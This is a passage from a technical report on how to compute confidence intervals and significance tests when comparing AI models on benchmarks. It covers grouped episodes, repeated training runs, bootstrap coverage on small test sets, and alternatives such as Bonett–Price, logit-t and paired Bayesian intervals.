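The design effect puts a number on what grouping costs. It is the variance of an estimate from grouped data divided by the variance that the same number of independent episodes would give. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, uses the standard approximation

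design effect = 1 + ρ(*B* − 1),

where *B* is the number of episodes per group and ρ is the intra-class correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If ρ is 0, episodes in the same group are no more alike than any others. If it is 1, they are copies. The number of episodes divided by the design effect is the effective sample size.

If the 200 episodes had come from 40 websites with five tasks each, and ρ were 0.25, the design effect would be 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, so the episodes would give only as much information as 100 independent ones. The standard error would rise from 3.6 to 5.0 points, and the 95% interval for the 8-point gap would run from about −1.9 to 17.9 instead of from 1.0 to 15.0. The interval would include zero even if ρ were only 0.08.

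The relevant ρ is that of the paired differences. When a website is equally hard for both agents, its difficulty cancels in the subtraction. The differences cluster only if A's lead over B is larger on some websites than on others, so grouping can matter less for a comparison than for a single model's score.

Miller measured the effect for single scores by running Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

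| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error, groups ignored | Standard error, groups included | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

These ratios imply a ρ of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H under the approximate formula. An evaluator can't guess the correction from a benchmark's format, since DROP and RACE-H are both reading tests.

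Miller computes the clustered standard error directly, without resampling. For a gap between two models it is

SE = (1/*n*) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (*d*_ic − *d̄*) )² ),

where *d*_ic is the paired difference on episode *i* of group *c* and *d̄* is the mean difference. The calculation adds up the deviations within each group before squaring. If a group's deviations point in different directions, they cancel and the group contributes little. If they all point the same way, the group's total is large. For averages over many groups, this formula and the cluster bootstrap give nearly the same answer.

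Correcting for clustering can change whether a difference is significant. In an example that Miller invented, one model trails another by 2.7 points on MGSM, and the paired clustered interval runs from −6.1 to 0.7. If the 2,500 questions were treated as independent, with the same correlation between the models, the interval would run from roughly −4.7 to −0.7 and exclude zero.

Since the penalty grows with group size, an evaluator with a fixed budget should add groups before adding episodes to existing ones. Anglin calculates the margin of error for 400 texts, a classifier that is right 90% of the time and a ρ of 0.1. The margin on either side of the estimate is 4.3 points with 10 texts per person and 9.3 points with 50.

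### Many tasks

Benchmarks for agents and robots often contain a few dozen tasks with many episodes each. Tasks are groups too, but the evaluator has to decide whether the claim covers only these tasks or also similar tasks that the benchmark doesn't contain. This choice rarely comes up with passages.

Sidorov and colleagues made the broader choice. They compared pairs of robot policies on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, with 20 trials per task in each of two settings. They paired the episodes by seed, computed the gap on each task and averaged the 50 gaps. Their interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap with 5,000 resamples, which draws tasks with replacement and then draws episode pairs with replacement inside each drawn task. If the 200 episodes of the running example were 10 tasks with 20 episodes each, the code would be:

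```
repeat 10,000 times:
    tasks = 10 random tasks from the 10, repeats allowed      # line 1
    for each task drawn:
        idx = 20 random episodes of that task, repeats allowed  # line 2
        task_gap = mean(score_A[task, idx]) - mean(score_B[task, idx])
    store the mean of the 10 task gaps
```

If the 10 tasks are the only ones of interest, the evaluator drops line 1 and goes through each task exactly once, which gives a stratified bootstrap. If the evaluator instead drops line 2 and uses all 20 episodes of each drawn task, the result is the cluster bootstrap.

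The choice affects the width of the interval because A's lead varies from task to task. Suppose A's true lead has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. For these 10 tasks, the standard error of the 8-point gap is 3.5 points and the interval is 1.2 to 14.8. For new tasks, the standard error is 4.7 points and the interval is about −1.2 to 17.2. More episodes per task would shrink the first interval towards zero, but the standard error for new tasks would never fall below 10 / √10 = 3.2 points without more tasks.

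Hierarchical bootstrap intervals tend to be slightly too wide. Each group's observed gap already includes random variation from which episodes were sampled, and resampling episodes within the group adds that variation again. In the website example (40 groups of five, ρ = 0.25), the standard error is 5.0 points with the cluster bootstrap and about 5.7 with the hierarchical bootstrap. The excess shrinks as groups get larger, because averaging over more episodes reduces this variation.

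Anglin tested both methods by simulation. She built a population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each, in which a classifier was right 90% of the time on average but more often on some people's texts than on others', with a ρ of about 0.1. She then drew samples of 5 to 50 people and counted how often each 95% interval contained the true value. With about 30 texts per person, an interval that ignored the grouping contained it only about 65% of the time. At 20 people, the cluster bootstrap interval contained it 91.7% of the time and the hierarchical bootstrap interval 94.7%. The versions of both bootstraps she used add one artificial person, with one success and one failure, to stabilize small samples. With about three texts per person, both versions came close to 95%, and the hierarchical interval was wider than it needed to be.

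Based on these results, she recommends the cluster bootstrap for small groups and the hierarchical bootstrap for large groups. With large groups, the hierarchical bootstrap's wider intervals seem to offset the cluster bootstrap's tendency to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few groups. The simulation covers one value of ρ and uses single scores instead of paired differences, so it is better evidence against ignoring the groups than for a fixed cut-off between the two methods.

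In *PonderPounce-WM*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) made the narrower choice on RoboMME, a benchmark where the choice matters. They resampled its 800 episodes, 50 from each of 16 tasks, as one pool. They were testing several versions of a robot model with an added training signal that teaches it to predict what the camera will see next. In the best version, the part of the model that chooses actions had no direct access to these predictions. This version beat an otherwise similar one with direct access by 3.42 points, with an interval from 1.08 to 5.92.

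The lead varied widely across tasks, from 26 points ahead on one memory task to 12 points behind on a task that required copying a demonstrated route. The 16 published task gaps have a standard deviation of about 9 points, which gives a standard error of 2.3 and, with the wider multiplier needed for 16 tasks, an interval from about −1.5 to 8.3. So the data support a difference on RoboMME's 16 tasks but don't settle whether it would carry over to other memory tasks. For the best version's lead of 7.42 points over a version without the training signal, the same calculation gives an interval that stays above zero, from about 1.8 to 13.0 instead of the published 4.75 to 10.21.

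Whether to resample tasks depends on what the result is for. A company that will use a robot for 16 known jobs should hold the tasks fixed. A claim that a method helps with memory in general needs the wider interval that comes from resampling tasks, and those tasks, like the episodes, should be close to a random sample.

### Repeated attempts and training runs

Evaluators often run a model several times on each episode because its behaviour is partly random. Jung and colleagues ran every version three times on the same 800 episodes, averaged the three results for each episode and resampled the 800 averages. This is the right procedure because the three attempts at one episode form a group. Treating the 2,400 attempts as independent would be the same mistake as with the mouse videos.

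Repeats do help, within limits. Miller splits the variance of an average score over *n* questions, with *K* attempts at each, into two parts:

Var = ( Var(*x*) + E[σ²] / *K* ) / *n*,

where Var(*x*) is the variation in difficulty between questions and E[σ²] is the average randomness of a model's answers to one question. More attempts reduce only the second part. If the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two attempts cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

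Repeated attempts also leave out the variation between training runs, which can be large. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) reports results for small language models from ten runs of the same recipe with different random seeds. Its standard errors imply that the runs' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on a grammar test, 3.7 on a test of keeping track of objects in a text and 7.8 on a test of word formation.

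Suppose that each method's scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one run per method, this variation contributes a standard error of 4 × √2 = 5.7 points to the gap between the methods. Including the 3.6 points from the choice of episodes gives a total standard error of √(5.7² + 3.6²) = 6.7 points, and the interval for the 8-point gap would run from about −5 to 21. With five runs per method, the standard error from training would fall to 2.5 points. An evaluator with only one run per method can't estimate the standard deviation between runs, so no way of resampling the episodes will include this variation in the interval.

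Sidorov and colleagues write that their interval describes the uncertainty of evaluating two trained models, not the variation between training runs. Jung and colleagues note the same limit, and their four versions with the new training signal all share a single training seed. Sharing a seed doesn't help much, because a change to the method changes the course of training anyway. Both robot papers still draw broader conclusions about methods than their intervals support, such as that a certain way of starting training improves the policy.

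A bootstrap interval can leave out the variation between training runs even when a study trains several. The contrastive-decoding study used ten seeds per method, but its bootstrap resamples only the test examples, with the same draw for all methods, and averages over the ten seeds each time. The interval therefore applies only to those trained models on new test examples. On the word-formation test, the variation between runs would add about 3.5 points to the standard error of a difference between two such methods, even after averaging over ten runs of each.

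### The run-level bootstrap in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, have had to face this problem because their training runs vary so much. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, set the pattern that many of them now follow. Others had already recommended bootstrap intervals for one task at a time, but with three to ten runs there is too little to resample. Agarwal and colleagues pooled the tasks:

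1. Train the algorithm *N* times on each of *M* tasks and reduce each run to one score, rescaled so that tasks are comparable.
2. Within each task separately, draw *N* of its *N* runs with replacement.
3. Compute the summary over all *M* × *N* drawn scores, and repeat.

This is a stratified bootstrap with the run as the unit. The tasks stay fixed, so the interval applies to new training runs on the same tasks but not to new tasks. Runs of two algorithms have no natural pairing, so for a difference the evaluator resamples each algorithm's runs separately and loses the large benefit that pairing gives with episodes.

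"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" (Agarwal et al., 2021) draws its main evidence from Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games that limits an algorithm to two to three hours of practice on each game. Most published results on the benchmark used three or five runs. The paper reports training five well-known algorithms 100 times each, then drawing small sets of runs from the 100 to see how much the reported medians depended on luck. One algorithm that had looked worse than another in the published figures was probably better. Reliable comparisons of medians needed 50 to 100 runs, and few projects can run that many.

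They therefore also proposed a steadier summary, the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the pooled scores and averages the rest. It gave much narrower intervals for the same number of runs. On a different benchmark of simulated robot control, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their inventors had claimed to beat.

They rejected one popular remedy, fixing the random seeds so that others can reproduce the numbers exactly. Results from fixed seeds don't show whether an algorithm would do well with other seeds, and some algorithms may benefit from the chosen seeds more than others.

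Later guides have kept the approach with some qualifications. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons, but warns that it generally needs more data to give tight intervals. It advises checking whether the scores allow a more powerful method, such as an interval based on Student's t-distribution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still refers readers to Agarwal and colleagues for comparisons across tasks, and describes reporting a single seed as an anecdote rather than an evaluation.

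In practice, researchers have been less careful about the number of runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses the stratified bootstrap on Atari games with 50,000 resamples but only three runs per game. More resamples can't make up for having so few runs, and Agarwal and colleagues had already found that stratified bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs.

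### Mixed-effects models as an alternative

Resampling works best when the data split into independent groups, but often they don't. *Visually Grounded Speech Models for Low-resource Languages and Cognitive Modelling* (2024) describes a test in which a model hears a word and chooses between images. The same images and recordings appear in many episodes, so two episodes may share an image while each shares a recording with a third episode. Because of this overlap, the episodes can't be divided into independent groups.

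The analysis in that case used a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the differences of interest together with the random variation from each source. For agents A and B on several tasks, it could take the form

log-odds of success = μ + α_model + *u*_task + *v*_episode + *w*_(model, task).

Here μ is an overall level and α is the fixed effect of the agent. The other terms are random effects, modelled as draws from normal distributions whose variances the regression estimates. They represent how hard the task is, how hard the episode is, and how much better or worse than usual an agent does on that task. The speech study fitted a model like this to each binary choice, with random effects for episodes, recordings, images, image classes and pairs of classes.

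Like resampling tasks, including the term *w* accounts for variation in A's advantage across tasks. A regression without it assumes that A's advantage, in log-odds, is the same on every task, and its interval will be too narrow for a claim about new tasks if the advantage varies. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of 7 language models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, includes such terms for model and benchmark, model and language, and benchmark and language. It leaves out the three-way term because there is only one score for each combination of the three, so the regression could not separate that term from noise.

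Sometimes the data can't support a statistical model with all the terms that a claim requires. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting word knowledge in translation, fitted statistical models in which the effects under study could differ between language models. The fits were singular, which usually means that the software estimated a variance as zero or a correlation as perfect because the data were not enough to estimate it well. The paper reports a simpler statistical model, in which each language model has its own overall level but the effects are the same for all. That choice is common and often unavoidable, but a singular fit is not evidence that the effects are the same.

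The bootstrap needs independent units at the top level and enough of them, but it doesn't assume that the scores follow a particular distribution. A mixed-effects model can handle overlapping groups and unequal numbers of episodes, and it shows which source of variation is largest, which helps in planning the next test. But it assumes that the random effects follow a particular distribution and that the evaluator has included the right ones. With 0-or-1 scores, its result is in log-odds, which the evaluator must convert back to percentage points.

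A fitted statistical model can also predict how two learned models will compare on a new task. Williams compared a graph neural network with a large language model at telling natural mixed-language sentences from altered ones in 11 language pairs. The network was more accurate on 4 of the 11. Using a Bayesian model that treats the pairs as draws from a common distribution, he estimated a 74% chance that the difference on the next language pair would be too small to matter, a 21% chance that the language model would be better and a 5% chance that the network would. The Bayesian model assumes that results on different tasks are measured on comparable scales, and he recommends a different method where they are not.

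For two models and one level of grouping, the cluster bootstrap is simpler than a mixed-effects model and easier for readers to check. A mixed-effects model is worth the extra assumptions when several sources of variation overlap, or when the evaluator wants to know how much each contributes.

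## When the interval can be trusted

Even if the evaluator pairs the scores and resamples the right units, a 95% bootstrap interval can contain the true difference much less than 95% of the time. The problem is worst on small test sets with success-or-failure scores. In one set of simulations with 15 episodes, the percentile interval contained the true difference only 63% of the time.

### How researchers measure coverage

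Nobody can check coverage on a real comparison, because the true gap is unknown. Researchers therefore invent a population in which they know it:

1. Fix the true probabilities. For example, only A succeeds on 17% of episodes and only B on 9%, so the true gap is 8 points.
2. Draw a small test set, say 20 episodes, at random with these probabilities.
3. Compute a 95% interval from those 20 episodes alone.
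4. Record whether the interval contains 8.
5. Repeat many times. The share of intervals that contain 8 is the method's coverage.

The result depends on the population chosen in step 1, so careful studies use many scenarios and report the worst one as well as the average. The measured coverage also has sampling error. With 300 repeats per scenario, the estimate for a method whose true coverage is 95% will typically be about 1.3 points too high or too low, and the lowest of several hundred such estimates would be about 91% by chance alone.

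### Coverage on small test sets

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the usual formula (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors), the percentile bootstrap and several alternatives. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of large samples approximately follow a normal curve. For each experiment, they drew 100 true success rates and generated 200 test sets per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 test sets in total.

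For a single model, 95% intervals from both the usual formula and the bootstrap contained the true success rate less than 95% of the time. With 100 questions, the usual interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Simulations of paired comparisons drew two success rates and a correlation between the models' answers, which was mostly positive. On the small question sets, every non-Bayesian interval fell well short of its target coverage.

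Arawjo covered 15 to 100 items and more kinds of data, and repeated each paired-comparison scenario 300 times. Some of his synthetic scenarios are very lopsided, such as a population in which B passes 52% of items and A passes none. He also drew small test sets from large sets of real benchmark results, treating the full results as the truth. The table gives the average coverage of 95% intervals for the gap between two models with success-or-failure scores.

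| Interval for the paired gap | Synthetic, 15 items | Synthetic, 50 | Synthetic, 100 | Real, 15 items | Real, 50 | Real, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 62.9% | 82.8% | 88.6% | 83.0% | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| BCa bootstrap | 55.1% | 77.9% | 85.6% | 78.2% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Paired Bayesian | 98.6% | 97.3% | 95.7% | 97.1% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 96.9% | 96.8% |

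On the synthetic data, none of the bootstrap variants reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. The best one, which adds a little random noise to each resampled value, reached 91.5%. Arawjo therefore advises strongly against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

The real benchmark data support a milder warning, since the percentile interval's coverage was about 1.5 points too low at 50 items and on target at 80. The synthetic suite deliberately includes many extreme cases, so its averages show how badly the interval can fail, while the real data better indicate how often it will. But 15 or 20 items were too few on both kinds of data. In another test, Arawjo ran eight prompts for sorting support tickets on the same 120 tickets and repeatedly drew 20 of them. The percentile interval contained the true difference between two prompts on 88% of draws and the BCa interval on 82%.

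The bootstrap does much better when scores can take many values. For paired scores on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, the percentile interval contained the true difference 91.7% of the time with 15 items and 94.5% with 100. For ratings from 1 to 5, the figures were 91.3% and 94.6%.

These figures all concern the gap between two models. For the success rate of one model, Arawjo found on synthetic data that the percentile interval contained the true rate 69% of the time with 15 items and 91% with 100. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for a single proportion that pulls the estimate slightly towards one half, contained it close to 95% of the time at every sample size.

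BCa did worse than the percentile interval on paired success-or-failure scores, but *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found the opposite for average scores on image segmentation and for two classification metrics. BCa had significantly higher coverage in all 99 combinations of metric and sample size it tested. In Arawjo's simulations of one model with continuous scores, BCa also had slightly higher coverage, at 91.8% against 90.7%. These findings are compatible with BCa's worse results on success-or-failure scores because its correction for skew helps with skewed continuous scores but does little when the data are a few +1s and −1s.

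### Success rates near 1

High success rates make the problem worse. Anglin simulated single classifiers with 10 to 250 cases and true success rates from 0.5 to 0.95. With high success rates and fewer than 50 cases, coverage from the usual formula was often below 90%, and in some conditions 60% or less. At a success rate of 0.95, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage at any of these sample sizes.

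Coverage can be this low because a small test set may contain no failures. A model that is right 95% of the time answers all 20 questions correctly in 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of 20-question test sets. Every resample of such a test set also contains only successes, so the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100% and misses the true value. Coverage therefore can't exceed 64%, even if the interval contains the true value for every other test set.

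Anglin proposes fixing this by adding one artificial success and one artificial failure (pseudo-counts) to the data before resampling. Some resamples then contain a failure even if the model never failed. This brought coverage to at least 95% in all the conditions she presents, with intervals no wider than BCa intervals.

For the F1 score, Anglin added one artificial case to each of the four groups: correct detections, false alarms, misses and correct rejections. In her simulations, 10% of cases were positive and the test sets had 30 to 500 cases. The ordinary percentile interval's coverage rarely reached 90% with up to 100 cases and was often below 95% with 100 to 300. The interval with the added cases almost always had the intended coverage. Anglin tested one classifier at a time, so her results don't establish that adding these cases also works for the difference between two F1 scores.

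### Why the bootstrap interval comes out too narrow

A bootstrap resample can contain only outcomes that the evaluator observed. If two models never disagree on 20 episodes, every paired difference is zero, so every resampled gap is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Suppose the models disagree on 5% of episodes in the population, with A ahead by 3 points. Then 36% of 20-episode test sets contain no disagreement, and the interval from each of those sets misses the true gap. Bowyer and colleagues show the same zero-width interval for single models on two real tests, one with 20 tool-use questions and the other with 15 competition mathematics problems.

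The interval can also mislead if the disagreements all go one way. Suppose A alone solves 4 of 20 episodes, B alone solves none, and they tie on the other 16. No resample can contain an episode that only B solves, so no resampled gap can fall below zero. The percentile interval runs from 5 to 40 points, which excludes zero even though the evidence that A is better is weak. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model, all four would favor the same model with probability 1/8.

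An interval that has collapsed to [0, 0] contains the true gap if that gap is zero, so it counts as a success. This helps to explain why the percentile interval in Arawjo's paired simulations covered the true gap only 78% of the time on average, yet wrongly indicated a difference about 2% of the time. The misses came mostly where the models differed.

**Skew.** The same thing happens less visibly when a few episodes have a large effect on the result. Suppose one model fails catastrophically on 2% of episodes, and these failures account for most of the gap. A test set of 30 episodes has a 55% chance of containing none of them. In that case, both the estimated gap and the spread of the scores are too small, so the interval is narrow even though the estimate is far off.

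With success-or-failure scores, the spread of the resampled gaps depends on the number of episodes where one model succeeds and the other fails. A sample that happens to contain too few of these episodes therefore also shortens the interval. The shape of the resampled gaps can't correct for this, because it comes from the same sample.

The bootstrap also ignores the uncertainty in the estimated spread, which makes its intervals too narrow when there are few units. For an average, they are about as wide as the usual formula with 1.96 would give, but with a slightly smaller standard deviation, because the bootstrap divides by *n* instead of *n* − 1. With a small sample, the right multiplier comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for this uncertainty, and is 2.14 for 15 episodes. If the differences followed a normal curve, the smaller standard deviation and multiplier would together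 lower coverage to about 92% at 15 episodes and 94.6% at 100. These figures nearly match what Arawjo measured for continuous scores and ratings, so most of the shortfall on such data seems to come from these two errors.

If episodes come in groups, whether the interval can be trusted depends on the number of groups. Anglin adjusts the effective sample size by multiplying it by (1.96 / *t*)², where *t* is the multiplier from the t-distribution with degrees of freedom one less than the number of groups. In the example with 40 websites, this lowers the effective sample size from 100 to about 94, and with five websites it would halve it. In her simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, the adjustment raised the coverage of one interval from 93.0% to 94.7%. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on the clustered standard error also contain the true value less often than they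 should on small sets of grouped questions, and that only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group kept its target coverage across sample sizes.

### Three training runs

Many studies that compare training methods train each method only three times. Three scores have only 10 distinct resamples if their order doesn't matter, so drawing 10,000 resamples repeats the same 10 averages, some more often than others.

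When a bootstrap resamples only three scores, it draws the lowest score all three times in 1 of 27 resamples on average, or 3.7% of the time. Since this is more than 2.5%, the 2.5th percentile of the resampled averages is the lowest score, and by the same reasoning the 97.5th percentile is the highest. The "95% interval" is therefore just the range of the three scores. If each score is equally likely to fall above or below the true average, all three fall on the same side a quarter of the time, so the range contains the true average only 75% of the time.

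For this reason, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran each condition three times and reported standard deviations in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a study of long reasoning in language models. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) points out more generally that a bootstrap interval from a small sample of fixed size can't achieve a very high confidence level, because the resampled average takes only a limited number of values.

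An interval from the t-distribution is valid for three runs if the scores roughly follow a normal curve, but the multiplier is then 4.30 instead of 1.96. With an interval that wide, the evaluator usually needs more runs.

### Bonett–Price for paired successes and failures

For success-or-failure scores on the same episodes, Arawjo recommends an interval that Bonett and Price published in 2012. Let *n*_A be the number of episodes that only A solves and *n*_B the number that only B solves. Then

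*p*_A = (*n*_A + 1) / (*n* + 2)

*p*_B = (*n*_B + 1) / (*n* + 2)

interval = (*p*_A − *p*_B) ± 1.96 √( (*p*_A + *p*_B − (*p*_A − *p*_B)²) / (*n* + 2) ).

This is the usual paired formula, applied after adding two artificial episodes, one that only A solves and one that only B solves. It works like Anglin's pseudo-counts, but without resampling.

For the 200-episode example, *p*_A = 35/202 = 0.173 and *p*_B = 19/202 = 0.094. The difference is 0.079 and the standard error is 0.036, so the interval runs from 0.9 to 15.0 points. This is almost the same as the percentile interval because the two artificial episodes have little effect when there are 52 disagreements.

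They matter a lot in the small cases:

| Data | Percentile bootstrap (points) | Bonett–Price (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 episodes, no disagreements | 0 to 0 | −12.6 to 12.6 |
| 20 episodes, 4 that only A solves | 5 to 40 | −2.3 to 38.6 |
| 200 episodes, 34 that only A solves, 18 that only B solves | 1.0 to 15.0 | 0.9 to 15.0 |

Across Arawjo's scenarios, the interval's coverage averaged 97.9%. The lowest coverage in any scenario was 91.7%, which is about what chance would produce with 300 repeats per scenario. However, with 15 items, coverage on synthetic data was 99.2%, so the intervals were wider than necessary and would miss some real differences.

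### Logit-t for bounded scores

Many scores are continuous and bounded, such as the share of subtasks completed, and a t interval can run past the end of their scale. If a model averages 0.95 on 20 episodes with a standard deviation of 0.15, the t interval runs from 0.88 to 1.02.

The logit-t interval avoids this by working on the logit scale, ln(*m* / (1 − *m*)), which has no end points. A standard version for a mean *m* between 0 and 1, with standard error SE, is

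*L* = ln( *m* / (1 − *m*) ) ± *t* × SE / ( *m*(1 − *m*) ),

where *t* is the Student's t multiplier for *n* − 1. The evaluator converts both limits back with 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)). In the example this gives 0.81 to 0.99.

Paired differences between such scores lie between −1 and 1. The evaluator can rescale each one to (*d* + 1) / 2, compute the logit-t interval and then undo the rescaling. Suppose the mean difference on 20 episodes is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The logit-t interval runs from 0.006 to 0.192 and the ordinary t interval from 0.006 to 0.194. They are almost the same because a small difference lies near the middle of the range.

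Arawjo's results show the same pattern. For single models with continuous scores, logit-t coverage averaged 95.1% and was 90% in the worst scenario, while t interval coverage averaged 91.4% and fell to 38%. For paired differences the averages were 95.0% and 94.9%, so the t interval does nearly as well when comparing two models on continuous scores. On 1-to-5 ratings the averages were also close, but the t interval's worst scenario fell to 74%, against 89% for logit-t. For ratings, Arawjo prefers a Bayesian interval with a weak prior, which gave similar coverage with slightly narrower intervals.

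### The paired Bayesian interval

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for paired successes and failures. It assumes that each episode gives each model a hidden score from a normal distribution, that the two hidden scores are correlated, and that a model succeeds when its hidden score is above zero. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 candidate sets of values from the prior. The success rates θ_A and θ_B are uniform between 0 and 1. The correlation is ρ = 2*r* − 1, where *r* follows a Beta(4, 2) distribution, which favours positive values.
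2. For each candidate, compute the probability that both models fail, *q*₀₀, from the two-dimensional normal distribution. The other three probabilities follow:

 both succeed: *q*₁₁ = θ_A + θ_B + *q*₀₀ − 1

 only A succeeds: *q*₁₀ = 1 − θ_B − *q*₀₀

 only B succeeds: *q*₀₁ = 1 − θ_A − *q*₀₀

3. Weight each candidate by the probability of the observed data. For the 200-episode example the weight is *q*₁₁¹¹⁰ × *q*₁₀³⁴ × *q*₀₁¹⁸ × *q*₀₀³⁸.
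4. Resample the candidates in proportion to their weights and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of θ_A − θ_B.

Given the prior and the assumptions, the resulting credible interval contains the true gap with 95% probability, and the share of resampled candidates in which θ_A exceeds θ_B is the probability that A is better.

Bowyer and colleagues' main test favours this method because they generated the data from the same distributions that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees the right average coverage for an exact Bayesian interval. When they generated data from other distributions, coverage still approached the target at least as fast as with the usual paired formula. They also tested fixed true success rates, with gaps of 0, 3 and 8 points. The two methods performed about the same when the models were equally good, and the Bayesian one did better at larger gaps.

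Arawjo's simulations are a more independent test because he didn't design his scenarios around this prior. The paired Bayesian interval averaged 97.4% coverage in those simulations, so it tended to be wider than necessary.

### Where the studies disagree on the substitute

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Bayesian interval, partly because it also works for grouped questions and metrics such as F1. Arawjo prefers Bonett–Price because its coverage was higher in the worst scenario (91.7% against 89.0%) and it is much faster to compute. In his simulations both intervals averaged about 26 or 27 points wide, so the choice makes little difference for an ordinary paired comparison.

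A modified May–Johnson interval, another formula for paired proportions, had an interval score of 0.245, better than 0.278 for Bonett–Price and 0.290 for the Bayesian interval. The score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the true value, so lower is better. The May–Johnson interval was also the narrowest of the three and averaged 96.2% coverage, but its coverage fell to 80% in its worst scenario, which Arawjo considered too risky for a default. An evaluator who knows that the two models disagree fairly often, in both directions, could reasonably choose it.

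The studies also disagree about the Bayesian method on larger test sets. Bowyer and colleagues write that their alternatives perform no worse than the usual formula on large test sets, while Arawjo reports that the paired Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 questions. A likely cause is that step 1 draws too few candidates, because fewer random candidates fit the data well as the test set grows. In the 200-episode example, a rough calculation suggests that 10,000 candidates give only as much information as 50 or fewer independent draws, too few to estimate the 2.5th percentile. Drawing a million candidates would fix this and take little extra compute.

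### Several hundred episodes and beyond

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula works well with thousands of questions, but they deliberately give no exact threshold for when it is safe. For success-or-failure scores, the number of episodes on which the models disagree matters more than the total number of episodes. Suppose models A and B run on the same 1,000 episodes and disagree on five, with only A succeeding on each of those. The percentile bootstrap interval for the difference in success rate is 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points, which excludes zero, while the Bonett–Price interval is −0.02 to 1.02, which includes it.

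With several hundred independent episodes and a few dozen disagreements in both directions, the percentile, Bonett–Price and usual paired intervals will agree closely, as they do in the example, and the evaluator can use whichever is convenient. For a plain gap in success rates, Bonett–Price needs only the four counts and a calculator, so it is worth computing as well. If it differs enough from the bootstrap interval to change the conclusion, the evaluator should report Bonett–Price.

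An analysis may also use only a small part of a large test set. FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems that Bowyer and colleagues discuss, has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three. An interval may therefore be reliable for the whole set but not for single categories. Averages over the worst episodes also use only a small part of the test set, so the evaluator should treat their bootstrap intervals as a lower limit on the uncertainty or check their coverage by simulation, using data that resemble the real scores.

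## How the interval compares with classical significance tests

The 95% interval for A's lead over B runs from 1.0 to 15.0 points, which excludes zero. Significance tests of whether a gap could be zero are much older than the bootstrap, and many comparisons still use them. On the 200 episodes, the common tests give p-values between 0.026 and 0.038.

### The paired t-test

The paired t-test divides the mean of the paired differences, *m*, by its standard error:

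*t* = *m* / (*s* / √*n*) = 0.080 / (0.505 / √200) = 0.080 / 0.0357 = 2.24.

If the true gap were zero, *t* would approximately follow Student's t-distribution with *n* − 1 = 199 degrees of freedom. A value at least 2.24 from zero in either direction would then occur 2.6% of the time, so the p-value is 0.026.

The t-test mainly needs the average of the differences to be roughly normal, and with 52 disagreements it is. Williams rules the test out for success-or-failure scores because the t-distribution is exact only if the differences themselves are normal, and here each one can only be −1, 0 or 1. His warning matters when there are few disagreements. Suppose that A and B disagree on 5 of 1,000 episodes and that A succeeds on all 5. The t-test again gives *t* = 2.24 and a p-value of 0.025, but if each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model, all 5 would favor the same one 6.25%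 of the time.

### McNemar's test and its variants

McNemar's test ignores the episodes on which the agents tie. With *n*_A episodes that only A solves and *n*_B that only B solves, its statistic is

χ² = (|*n*_A − *n*_B| − 1)² / (*n*_A + *n*_B) = (|34 − 18| − 1)² / 52 = 225 / 52 = 4.33.

If the agents were equally good, this statistic would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.038. The −1 is a continuity correction, which adjusts for approximating whole-number counts with a continuous distribution. Without it, the statistic is 256 / 52 = 4.92 and the p-value is 0.027.

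A computer can also add up the coin-toss probabilities instead of using the approximation. This exact form of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.036, the same as the coin-toss argument at the start of the report.

The exact test is cautious because its possible p-values are few and far apart. With five disagreements, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so the test can never reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The mid-p form counts only half the probability of the observed split. A split of exactly 34 to 18, in either direction, has a total probability of 0.019, so the mid-p value is 0.036 − 0.019/2 = 0.027. The mid-p form has more power, but it doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5%. With five disagreements, it rejects whenever all five go the same way, which happens in 6.25% of such comparisons between equally good agents.

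### The sign-flip permutation test

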